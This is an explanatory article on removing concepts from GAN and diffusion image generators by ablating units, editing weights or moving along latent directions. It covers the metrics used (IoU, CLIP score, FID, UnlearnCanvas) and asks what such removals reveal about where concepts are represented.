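# Removing concepts from image generators, and what it shows about identifying concepts

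## What image generators compute, and what removing a concept can test

Concept removal means altering an image generator, a neural network that produces pictures, so that it stops drawing one chosen thing, such as trees, smiles or a particular painter's style. Developers want this because generators can copy the styles of working artists and produce nude or violent pictures, two of the problems that *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) addresses. Removing a concept can also test which part of the network represents it. A generator that draws convincing trees must hold information about trees somewhere among its millions of numbers. If switching off one small part of the network removes the trees from its pictures but leaves the churches, sky and grass unchanged, that is some evidence that the part represents trees.

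Here, a concept is something a person can name and recognise in images, such as an object, an attribute or a style. A concept annotation is a label, from a person or a machine, recording that the concept is present in an image or part of one. Identification means finding the part of a model that represents the concept, rather than something that only correlates with it. Telling these apart is most of the difficulty, and the problem takes different forms in the two main families of generator.

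### From a random vector to a picture

The older family is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Training involves two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. The two have opposite goals with respect to a single quantity:

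$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In the ideal limit, the generator reproduces the distribution of the training images exactly, and the best possible discriminator outputs one half for every image. After training, the generator alone turns a new z into an image in a single pass.

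That pass goes through a series of layers, and most work on removing objects from GANs is done at one of them. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits the generator in two at a chosen layer, writing r = h(z) for everything up to the split and x = f(r) for everything after it. The intermediate result r is a stack of small maps whose positions correspond roughly to positions in the final image. Each map is one unit, and the layer studied most in the paper had 512 units. Since f produces the whole image from r, r must contain the information about any visible tree. The open question is whether a few units carry that information separately from everything else.

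Units in different layers match different things. In a GAN that generates living rooms and has 14 convolutional layers, Bau and colleagues found that almost no units in the first layer matched objects, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. So if a generator of church pictures has a unit whose map is high wherever a tree stands, the unit may represent trees, or it may respond to green, leafy texture, which in pictures of churches nearly always belongs to a tree.

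### From noise to a picture, under a prompt

A diffusion model is trained on images to which a known amount of random noise ε has been added. Its network, ε_θ, learns to predict ε from the noisy image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it until a picture is left.

Running diffusion on full-size pixels is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that generating 50,000 samples from one strong pixel-based model takes about five days on a single A100 processor. They instead trained a separate autoencoder, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and expands it again, and ran the diffusion on the latent. Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of the erasure literature, has this design. According to *Principles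 and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), its denoising network, a U-Net, has about 860 million parameters, and its text encoder has 123 million.

*A-STAR* (2023) gives the order of events for a text prompt: encode the text, draw a random latent, run T denoising steps, decode the result into pixels. The text encoder turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Those vectors reach the image through cross-attention layers, which compute

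$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position in the half-finished image supplies a query, a row of Q. Multiplying each token's vector by two learned matrices, W_K and W_V, gives its key and value. When a position's query closely matches a token's key, the token gets a large weight there, and its value contributes more to that position. Given the prompt "a church beside a tree", the token "tree" should get most of its weight in the region where the tree is forming. *A-STAR* shows such maps for "cat" and "bird", each highlighting the right animal. Gandikota and colleagues edit W_K and W_V because they see cross-attention as the mechanism that assigns visual meaning to text tokens.

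*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes how newer generators, such as SD3 and Flux, replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, using separate weights for each. A method that depends on finding W_K and W_V in a U-Net needs some adaptation to work on these models.

One more mechanism matters for erasure. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network to predict noise both with the prompt and without it, by dropping the prompt at random during training. At each generation step they combine the two predictions:

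$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

Here z is the noisy latent, c the prompt and w the strength of guidance. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it. With w = 2 the result is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the prompt's contribution has tripled from 0.2 to 0.6. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) gives the same rule with γ = 1 + w. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at γ = 1 there is no guidance, and above 1 the image moves away from what the model would have drawn without a prompt. Stronger guidance makes individual pictures better but less varied. The difference between the two predictions is useful for erasure because it estimates, at every step, what the word "tree" adds, and some methods retrain the model to go in the opposite direction.

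### The common procedure

In nearly all the experiments, the researcher specifies a concept, using labelled images or words in a prompt, and finds a part of the model that seems to be associated with it. The researcher then alters that part, predicts how the output should change, and measures the actual change.

Ablation, the gentlest alteration, sets chosen units or features to zero while the rest of the model runs as before. In the notation of Bau and colleagues, if U is the chosen set of units, the original image is f(r_U, r_rest) and the ablated image is f(0, r_rest). Both images use the same z, so any difference between them comes from ablating U.

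Concept erasure is the broader term for altering a model, usually by changing its weights, so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Authors also call it unlearning, and some mean something stronger by it than others. For Gandikota and colleagues, erasing a concept means preventing the model from generating it. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes in one place a model that can no longer "represent or generate" the concept, and in another a model that works as if it had never seen the concept in training. An experiment that counts trees in the output tests only the weakest of these meanings, that the model no longer generates the concept.

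The prediction is the step that papers most easily skimp on. For the supposed tree unit, "trees will disappear" is a poor one, because the rival explanation predicts nearly the same thing. The two come apart elsewhere:

| Where to look | If the unit represents trees | If it responds to green texture |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's map over church pictures | High on trees | High on trees, and on any lawn or ivy |
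| Leafy trees after ablation | Gone, with wall or sky in their place | Discoloured or smeared, perhaps past recognition |
| Lawns and ivy after ablation | Unchanged | Damaged |
| Bare winter trees after ablation | Gone | Unchanged |

### Four claims that a removal might support

The weakest claim is a correlation, that the unit is active where trees are. Testing this requires only annotated pictures, not an intervention, and the green-texture unit passes easily. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit that correlates highly with an object might not cause it to appear.

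Dependence is the claim that the generator needs the part to draw the concept. Ablation is the right test, since it shows whether trees still appear when the unit is off. But the green-texture unit may pass this test too. If the generator cannot draw a leafy tree without green texture, its trees depend on the unit even though the unit does not represent trees. A negative result is also ambiguous. Objects tend to depend on several units at once, so if a tree still appears with one unit off, it may have been relying on nineteen others.

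The tree unit differs from the texture unit in selectivity, the claim that a part affects little besides its concept. Testing this means checking whether lawns and ivy change too. Selectivity takes the most work of the claims to support, because it is always relative to what somebody thought to check. Damage elsewhere does not necessarily refute it, since the way the part was altered may have caused the damage. Cassano and colleagues worked with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. The features detected and located objects reliably but worked poorly for removing them directly. Pushing them strongly downwards gave the diffusion model internal values unlike any it normally produces, and the pictures had severe artefacts. Removal was much cleaner when the researchers used the features only to find the object, then overwrote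 those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same image.

The last claim is that the model can no longer produce the concept at all. Ablating one unit is weak evidence for this, since other units or an unusual input may still produce a tree. Changing the weights can also leave the ability in place. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had models forget six styles one after another and found that forgetting later styles could bring back earlier ones. They conclude that some methods do not really remove the ability.

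These claims do not form a sequence in which each includes the one before. For example, a generator so damaged that it outputs only grey has lost the ability to draw trees, but damaging it has not identified where trees were represented. Dependence and selectivity together are the most important evidence for identifying a concept. If the aim is to keep a harmful image out of circulation, the generator must lose the ability to produce it, and it doesn't matter where the concept was represented.

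### How researchers measure the result

Measuring how much of a concept was removed requires a detector or classifier, another network that labels the generated images. Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which assigns a label to each pixel and covers 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Such a network is reliable only on images like those in its training data, and it made errors on distorted bedrooms from an older GAN. A clumsy removal also produces distorted images, so if the network detects no tree, the tree may be gone or just too distorted for the network to recognize.

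The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which produce similar vectors for pictures and captions that belong together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c and v are the vectors of the caption and the image. They multiplied by 2.5 because the raw cosines ran only from about 0 to 0.4. They built the score to judge captions, but work on generators uses it to judge images, often with the plain cosine, as *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) defines it. The 31.32 that Gandikota and colleagues report for unedited Stable Diffusion looks like a cosine of 0.31 times 100. The score can usually detect a single wrong noun. Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle",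 and the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, which is good but leaves about one wrong noun in eight undetected.

For overall image quality the usual figure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They pass real and generated images (50,000 of the latter) through Inception, an image classifier, and take the mean m and covariance C of its internal features for each set:

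$$\|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscript w marks the real images. A lower FID is better, and FID is zero when the means and covariances match. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) cites a warning that patterns resembling the classes of ImageNet, Inception's training set, strongly influence FID. If the real images contain trees, removing trees perfectly should raise FID slightly. FID values from different reference sets are also not comparable. Unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.49 in the tests of Gandikota and colleagues, while the nine erasure methods in *UnlearnCanvas* range from 54 to 182 on other images.

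UnlearnCanvas is the benchmark that recurs most in this literature, and its design addresses selectivity directly. Zhang and colleagues took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and had a commercial photo editor render every one in 60 styles, of which they use 50 for evaluation. Every picture therefore carries two annotations, object and style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the set and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles. After an erasure method has altered the model, they generate images from prompts of the form "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style" and compute three scores:

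- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images from prompts for the erased concept that the classifier does not assign to that concept.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind. If the target is trees, these are the other 19 objects.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is its accuracy on the other kind, which for trees means the styles.

The retention scores are needed to interpret unlearning accuracy. ESD, which retrains the model, and UCE, the weight edit of Gandikota and colleagues, both reach about 98% unlearning accuracy on styles. But in-domain retention is 81% for ESD and 60% for UCE, and cross-domain retention is 94% for ESD and 48% for UCE.

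A classifier fine-tuned on real paintings from the WikiArt collection labeled only 56.7% of generated images correctly, which is too inaccurate to use for measurement. With the artificial styles in UnlearnCanvas, accuracy reaches 98%. But each "style" erased here is a photo filter, which is far more uniform than a painter's work.

The classifiers also have no "none of these" label. After ESD erases an object, the resulting pictures tend to show nothing identifiable, only something like waves or foliage, and the classifier labels most of them "Sea" or "Trees". A method can therefore score well on forgetting by producing unidentifiable pictures. The classifier also responds to leafy texture much as the suspect unit does. The scores don't directly measure damage to anything without a label. If erasing trees also took the green out of lawns, retention would fall only if this changed how the classifier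 labelled one of the other 19 objects or the 50 styles.

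## Switching off the units of a GAN that draw an object

Real GANs have units like the tree unit in the earlier example. In a GAN that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues found that unit 365 of the fourth layer draws trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass and unit 276 towers, although the training images had no object labels. Using a method they call GAN Dissection, they first looked for units whose activation maps overlap with an object in the generated picture. They then forced groups of units off and on to test whether the object disappears and appears with them.

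The main experiments use Progressive GANs, which gain layers for finer detail during training. Each generator draws a single type of scene, such as churches, kitchens, bedrooms or conference rooms.

### Scoring the overlap between a unit and an object

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the follow-up to GAN Dissection, describes a GAN whose fourth layer has 512 units. Each unit has a map of 8 × 8 values, and the final image has 256 × 256 pixels, so each value covers a patch of 32 × 32 pixels.

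To compare a unit with trees, Bau and colleagues enlarge its map to the size of the picture and mark every pixel above a threshold t as active. Separately, the segmentation network marks every pixel that it labels as tree. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them, over many random pictures:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

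Here r_u↑ is the enlarged map of unit u, and s_c(x) is the mask for concept c in the picture x. Suppose 300 pixels are active, 400 show trees, and 180 are in both masks. The union is 300 + 400 − 180 = 520 pixels, so the IoU is 180/520, or about 0.35. A perfect match has an IoU of 1. Real units with a clear meaning have IoUs similar to the one in this example. A table unit in a dining-room GAN reached 0.34, and a sofa unit in a living-room GAN reached 0.29.

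If the threshold t is very low, the unit is active nearly everywhere, and if t is very high, it is active nearly nowhere. In both cases, knowing that a pixel is active gives little information about whether it shows a tree. For each pair of unit and concept, Bau and colleagues therefore pick the threshold that makes the two masks most informative about each other, measured by their mutual information divided by their joint entropy. They do this on a separate set of images, so that the threshold isn't fitted to chance patterns in the images used for scoring.

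IoU penalises labels that are too broad as well as labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that is active on the dogs and the cat gets an IoU of 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". If the score were only the share of pictures activating the unit that contain the concept, "animal" and "pet" would both get 1.

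In tests on image classifiers and language models, Oikarinen and colleagues randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, or doubled their number. IoU was one of only 5 metrics out of 18 whose scores reliably dropped in response. It did less well at separating right labels from wrong ones for units whose function was already known, scoring 0.81, while the plain correlation between a unit's values and the labels scored 0.88. The threshold probably explains the gap, because it discards how strongly a unit responds.

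Bau and colleagues accept a label if the IoU exceeds 0.05 and the two masks agree on more than three quarters of the pixels. The IoU cutoff is less lenient than it looks next to 0.35, because an 8 × 8 map cannot follow the outline of a tree. In the 2020 version, the activation threshold also limits the score, because a unit counts as active only on the top 1% of its values. If trees cover 10% of all pixels, a unit whose active pixels all lie on trees scores only 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The 2020 cutoff of 0.04 is therefore stricter than it seems, and IoU values from the two papers are not comparable.

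In the pictures behind the scores, the dining-room unit matched tables that varied in colour, material, shape, viewing angle and amount of clutter. According to Bau and colleagues, the only obvious thing these regions have in common is that they are tables. This is good evidence that the unit doesn't simply respond to a texture, but weaker evidence that it doesn't respond to position, since tables probably tend to appear low and near the middle of pictures of dining rooms.

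To check its automatic labels, GAN Dissection collected 5 to 9 human descriptions of each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room GAN, based on the pictures in which the unit was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method had confidently labeled 154 of these units, and for 149 of them most raters judged the label accurate. In one of the five failures, people called a unit "sofa" after looking at the 20 pictures in which it was most active, but the automatic count over 1,000 pictures found mostly ceilings, so it isn't clear that the people were right.

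For the other 47 units, people agreed on a description but the method had no confident label. One of them draws white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the segmentation network has no label for. GAN Dissection could only find the objects, parts and materials in that network's vocabulary, and the top, bottom, left and right halves that Bau and colleagues derived from each object class. People did not agree on a description for the remaining 311 units, so most units in this layer have no clear meaning.

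### From overlap to cause

A high IoU is only a correlation. All 512 units in the layer get their values from the same random vector, so earlier layers could activate a unit along with the units that draw trees, even if later layers don't use it. Conversely, a unit with a mediocre IoU, active on hedges and roofs as well as trees, may contribute a lot to every tree.

To separate these cases, Bau and colleagues compare the ablated picture, x_a = f(0, r_rest), with a picture x_i in which they insert the same units, which means turning them up to a constant k:

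$$x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

They can do either across the whole layer or only at chosen positions. For trees, k holds each unit's average value at positions where the picture shows a tree. If the units cause trees, trees should disappear from x_a and appear in x_i. The average causal effect puts a number on this:

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}$$

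Dividing by the object's normal frequency makes the effects on rare and common objects comparable. If trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, but cover 18% after insertion and 4% after ablation, the effect is (18 − 4)/10 = 1.4.

Insertion contributes 0.8 of that 1.4, and ablation contributes 0.6. Units that raised tree cover to 24% when inserted but removed nothing when ablated would also score 1.4, even though the generator doesn't need them to draw trees. The relevant figure for removal is the 0.6, which means that ablation removed 60% of the tree pixels. Bau and colleagues report their removal experiments as the share of pixels removed.

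Since an object tends to depend on several units, the next problem is choosing a set. Trying every set of 20 units out of 512 is hopeless, since there are more than 10³⁵ of them. Instead, Bau and colleagues give every unit a dial, α_u, which runs from 0 (the unit works normally) to 1 (the unit is fully ablated or fully inserted). At the chosen positions, the two pictures become

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r\big) \qquad\qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha\odot k+(1-\alpha)\odot r\big)$$

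where ⊙ multiplies each unit's map by that unit's own number. A unit with α_u = 0.3, for example, keeps 70% of its value in the ablated picture. Gradient descent then adjusts all 512 dials together to solve

$$\alpha^{*}=\arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\,\|\alpha\|_2\big)$$

The first term favours settings that make the object appear and disappear. The second penalises large dial values, which pushes the search towards a small set of units. Each dial starts at the unit's IoU divided by the highest IoU of any unit, and the search then corrects this initial guess using the unit's causal effect. Half of the positions used in the search already contain the object, and the other half don't but would if every unit in the layer took its value from k. Without this selection, a search for door units in church pictures would mostly use positions in sky, grass and trees, where no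 door will appear.

At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the highest α and reset the rest to zero. The number 20 is a convention that lets them compare different objects and scenes on equal terms, not an estimate of how many units draw a tree.

One weakness is that the same segmentation network guides the search and measures the result. In principle, the search could favour units whose ablation stops that network from recognising trees without removing them from the image. The main evidence against this is the published pictures, in which the trees shrink or vanish while the buildings remain.

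The 2020 follow-up drops the search and makes several other changes:

| | Bau and colleagues, 2018 | Bau and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for an active pixel | The most informative one for each unit and concept | The top 1% of the unit's values |
| Choice of 20 units to ablate | Highest α after the search | Highest IoU |
| Value of an inserted unit | Its average where the object is present | Its own top-1% threshold |
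| Vocabulary | 336 object classes, 29 parts, 25 materials | 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials, 11 colours |

### What disappears and what stays

Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains and windows from 1,000 random pictures made by the conference-room GAN. For each kind of object, they ablated a different set of 20 of the 512 units in a layer, and the same set worked in every picture. Ablating the 20 units for tables or chairs usually only made those objects smaller and sparser, and rarely removed them entirely.

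In a separate experiment on units that cause visual artefacts, switching off 20 random units barely changed image quality (the FID went from 43.16 to 43.17). So whether the curtains disappear depends on which units are switched off.

How easily an object can be removed also depends on the scene. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units in each of five GANs. Windows mostly vanished from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs had been in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, and in others similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them. Bau and colleagues hypothesize that an object is hard to remove when it is almost always present in the training pictures of a scene, as chairs are in conference rooms and windows are in bedrooms, where building codes require them. This fits the results, but it does not explain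 how the network still draws chairs when 20 chair units are off.

In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues ablated the church GAN's 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, and the number of tree pixels in 10,000 random pictures fell by 53.3%. They chose these units by overlap alone, so ablating 20 units chosen for their causal effect might have removed more.

That is strong evidence of dependence. The evidence for selectivity is weaker, because the 53.3% covers only trees, and the finding that buildings stayed the same comes from looking at example pictures. Still, where a tree had covered part of a church in those pictures, ablation left walls and windows that fit the rest of the building. If the units had supplied only green texture, removing them would more likely have left a discoloured tree. Bau and colleagues take the newly visible walls as a sign that the generator computes more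 of the scene than the final picture shows, including parts of the building behind the tree.

They ran a similar test on a network that classifies photographs by type of scene. Removing the 20 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts cut its accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy over all 365 types of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Those 20 units accounted for nearly all of the classifier's ability to recognise ski resorts, whereas almost half the tree pixels remained after the church generator lost the 20 units that best matched trees. The comparison is again uneven, because the classifier's units were chosen for their effect and the generator's for their match.

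In a GAN that generates kitchens, unit 314 matches parts of windows. A threshold of 8.03 on its peak value predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether an image will contain a large window (one covering more than 5% of the image). But the generator often draws large windows while unit 314 is inactive, so other units must be able to produce them. Ablating unit 314 therefore could not remove every window, even if its map closely follows the windows on which it is active.

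### Concepts spread over many units

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences*, looked for the reason why chairs survive, using a conference-room GAN of the same design. They traced it to pixel normalisation, a routine step in Progressive GANs that keeps the numbers inside the network from growing out of control. At every position, it divides the value of each of the M units by the root mean square of all of them:

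$$b^{j}=\frac{a^{j}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}(a^{i})^2+\epsilon}}$$

At a position with four units, a painting unit might have the value 6 and the other three the value 2. The mean square is (36 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 12, and its root is 3.46. Dividing by this root turns each of the three smaller values into 2/3.46 = 0.58. Setting the painting unit to zero lowers the mean square to 3 and the root to 1.73, so each of the other three becomes 2/1.73 = 1.15, twice its value before the ablation.

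The effect on the picture depends on those other units. For chairs, the effect is spread so evenly that the highest-ranked units account for at most half of the total. The remaining units are amplified and compensate, and Liu and colleagues still found chairs after ablating the top 80 units. Paintings and ceiling lights depend on fewer units and disappeared after 20 or fewer were ablated. The surrounding ceiling cleanly replaced the lights. Wall replaced the paintings, but doors and windows also appeared nearby, because the units for those objects had the next-largest effects at that spot.

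To check that normalisation was responsible, Liu and colleagues compared four runs of the generator. The painting units u were either on (u) or off (u′), and the divisors in layers 4 to 13 had either their values from before the ablation (β) or those from after it (β′). If Y is the resulting picture, the contribution of normalisation is the difference between two differences:

$$[Y(\beta',u')-Y(\beta',u)]-[Y(\beta,u')-Y(\beta,u)]$$

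With the divisors frozen at their old values, ablation removed the paintings and the wall around them, leaving a yellow background. Wall filled the gap only when the divisors could adjust. This affects how to interpret a removal, but the evidence covers only three kinds of object in one generator, so it may not account for every object that is hard to remove, such as the windows in bedrooms.

If Liu and colleagues are right, a door that appears when the painting units are off comes from door units that the ablation never touched and that normalisation then amplified. Its appearance need not mean that the painting units also had something to do with doors. Their account also suggests another explanation for the walls behind the trees. Bau and colleagues suggest that the church generator may compute these walls in advance and the tree hides them. But later layers might also fill in a wall because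 the tree units are off, much as they fill in the wall behind a painting. The finished pictures would look the same in either case, but freezing the divisors in the church GAN would help to decide between the two explanations.

Pixel normalisation also shows that a generator with more units that overlap with objects need not be one whose objects are easier to remove. When Bau and colleagues compared versions of the Progressive GAN with and without it, the version with normalisation had 19% more units that matched a labelled concept. But normalisation also makes some of those objects harder to remove by ablation.

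Image classifiers also spread concepts across units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weighted combination of units for each of 682 labelled concepts and used it to mark where the concept appeared in a picture. On average the combinations did better than the best single unit, and for some colours up to four times better. Performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. They also found that a unit often helps to encode several concepts, which is likely because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are things to tell apart in a complex scene. If a unit contributes to both trees and hedges, ablating it to remove trees will also affect hedges.

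Some concepts are concentrated in few enough units that switching those units off also works in generators other than GANs. *ConceptPrune* (2024), for instance, erases Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion by pruning a group of neurons, and the objects in the picture remain.

Ablating units one at a time can also miss shared responsibility altogether. Suppose that either of two units, A and B, is enough to draw a window. Switching off A changes nothing, and neither does switching off B, so both appear irrelevant. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, deal with this by ablating many combinations of units. They then credit each unit with its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory:

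$$\gamma(m_i)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[V(S_i(R)\cup\{m_i\})-V(S_i(R))\big]$$

The formula takes every order R in which the n units can be switched on and averages the change in the network's output, V, when unit m_i is switched on. S_i(R) is the set of units already on at that point. In the example, A adds the window if it is switched on first and nothing if it is second, so its value is one half, as is B's. With many units there are too many orders to go through them all, so Dixit and colleagues estimate the average from a random sample. Because V is a picture here, each unit's value is also a picture, which shows how much the unit adds to each pixel.

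Dixit and colleagues applied this to a simpler GAN that draws faces, with 1,987 units in six layers, and grouped units with similar contributions. In their examples, ablating a group for brown hair made the person blond, and ablating a group for blond hair made the person brunette. Ablating the group for teeth turned a broad smile into one with closed lips. When they ablated the groups for eyes and teeth together, the lips also closed, but a dark patch replaced the eyes. They suggest that hair colour and teeth have natural substitutes and eyes do not.

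This fits with the idea that an object is hard to remove when it is in every training picture, but the two GANs fail differently. The conference-room GAN still draws chairs, while the face GAN draws something that isn't a face. The hair results raise a separate difficulty. Hair in a picture has to have some colour, so removing brown means replacing it with another colour.

The dark patch is also an example of what Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call an unfaithful intervention, one whose output the original generator could never have produced. Forcing units to arbitrary values can cause this, for example when a very large value saturates later parts of the network. Setting a unit to zero carries some of the same risk, since the unit may never be zero while its neighbours have the values they do. Besserve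 and colleagues instead overwrite a group of units with the values that group had in another generated picture. They recommend working with groups because the values of many units are tied together, so a single unit may have no separate meaning. On this view, it would be no surprise if switching off unit 314 failed to remove windows, and the generator could still have a distinct part for them.

### Doors in walls but not in the sky

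Insertion tests the other half of the causal claim, that the units are enough to produce the object. Bau and colleagues turned up 20 door units in the church GAN at a single position of the 8 × 8 map. When that position was on the wall of a building, a door appeared whose size, angle, material and style suited the building. They set the units to the same values each time, so these details must have come from the rest of the layer. Examples on their project page include a heavy door facing left in a big stone wall and a small curtained door facing right in a hut.

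In most places, however, the same 20 values produced no door, for example in the sky or on a tree. Insertion worked best where a door would be plausible, especially on top of an existing window. In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures and found the same pattern. Where a picture already had a door, insertion could make it bigger, which also adds door pixels. A positive causal effect for doors can therefore mean new doors, larger doors or both.

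Averaging the effect over all positions also describes such units poorly. Suppose that insertion always works on walls and never in the sky or on trees. In a picture that is one-fifth wall, the average would look like a weak effect everywhere, although the effect is complete on the walls and absent elsewhere. Bau and colleagues therefore also report the effect separately for each kind of background.

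The signal from an inserted door gets past the point of insertion, but later layers suppress it according to what surrounds the door. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) turned up the door units at different positions in layer 4 and measured how much every later layer changed, relative to the normal size of its values. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger for doors near a building and smaller for doors near trees or sky.

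The 20 units cause doors, but only with a suitable background, and a picture without a door does not prove that the door units are off. Bau and colleagues do not establish how the later layers suppress the door. Their measurements show where the signal weakens, but not which units weaken it.

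## Editing with directions and concept layers learned from attribute labels

Bau and colleagues could compare the outline of a tree with the map of a single unit, but a person's age has no outline because it shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face. Methods for editing such attributes start from a label for the whole picture, which records only whether the attribute is present. Some use the labels to search a trained generator for a latent direction, a direction in its input or internal space along which one attribute changes. Others give the generator a layer with a separate slot for each labelled concept.

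### A boundary between faces with and without glasses

The simplest way to find a direction is to assume that a flat boundary separates the latent vectors of faces with glasses from those of faces without. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) call this approach InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN and scored each one for head pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, using a classifier trained on CelebA, a labelled set of celebrity photographs.

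The classifier is unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones, so Shen and colleagues kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. They used 70% of these to fit a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. Accuracy was above 95% for every attribute on the other 30%, but ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose on the 480,000 faces they had not selected.

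Let n be the boundary's normal, a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Then nᵀz is the signed distance of a latent vector z from the boundary. If g is the generator and f the classifier's score for glasses, the assumption and the edit are

$$f(g(z))=\lambda\, n^{T}z \qquad\qquad z_{\text{edit}}=z+\alpha n$$

The edit changes the score by λα, so a positive α adds glasses and a negative α removes them. But when a large edit moves a face more than 5 units from the boundary, the result no longer looks like the same person. With 512 dimensions, fewer than one random vector in a million lies that far from a given boundary, so the generator almost never received such inputs in training. Besserve and colleagues call this problem an unfaithful intervention.

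Even small edits have side effects when two directions are not at right angles. The cosine between the age and glasses directions was 0.38, and between gender and glasses it was 0.52, while pose and smile were nearly orthogonal to everything else. Shen and colleagues trace this to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. Their remedy is to subtract from one direction, n₁, its projection onto the other, n₂:

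$$n_1' = n_1-(n_1^{T}n_2)\,n_2$$

For example, a latent space might have two dimensions, with (1, 0) as the age direction and (0.38, 0.925) as the glasses direction. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is 0.38. The vector z = (0.5, 1.2) produces an older person with glasses, since its age distance is 0.5 and its glasses distance is 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.925 × 1.2 = 1.30. An edit with α = −2 along the glasses direction moves z to (−0.26, −0.65). This removes the glasses, since the glasses distance is now −0.70, but it also makes the person young, since the age distance is now −0.26.

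Subtracting the projection turns the glasses direction into (0.38, 0.925) − 0.38 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.925). The same edit now leads to (0.5, −0.65). The age distance is still 0.5 and the glasses distance is −0.41, so the person stays old and loses the glasses. The edit is a little weaker because the glasses distance falls by 1.71 instead of 2.

In the actual generator, Shen and colleagues used projection to add glasses without visibly changing age or gender. But projection can only protect attributes that have a label. In *InterFaceGAN*, the longer version of the work, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found one example where the edited hair had merged with the background. They suggest adding a background predictor as another condition.

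They also measured side effects by editing 2,000 faces and scoring them again. In the Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but making people older barely changed the glasses score. The cosine between two directions is symmetric, so it cannot show which edit has the larger side effect.

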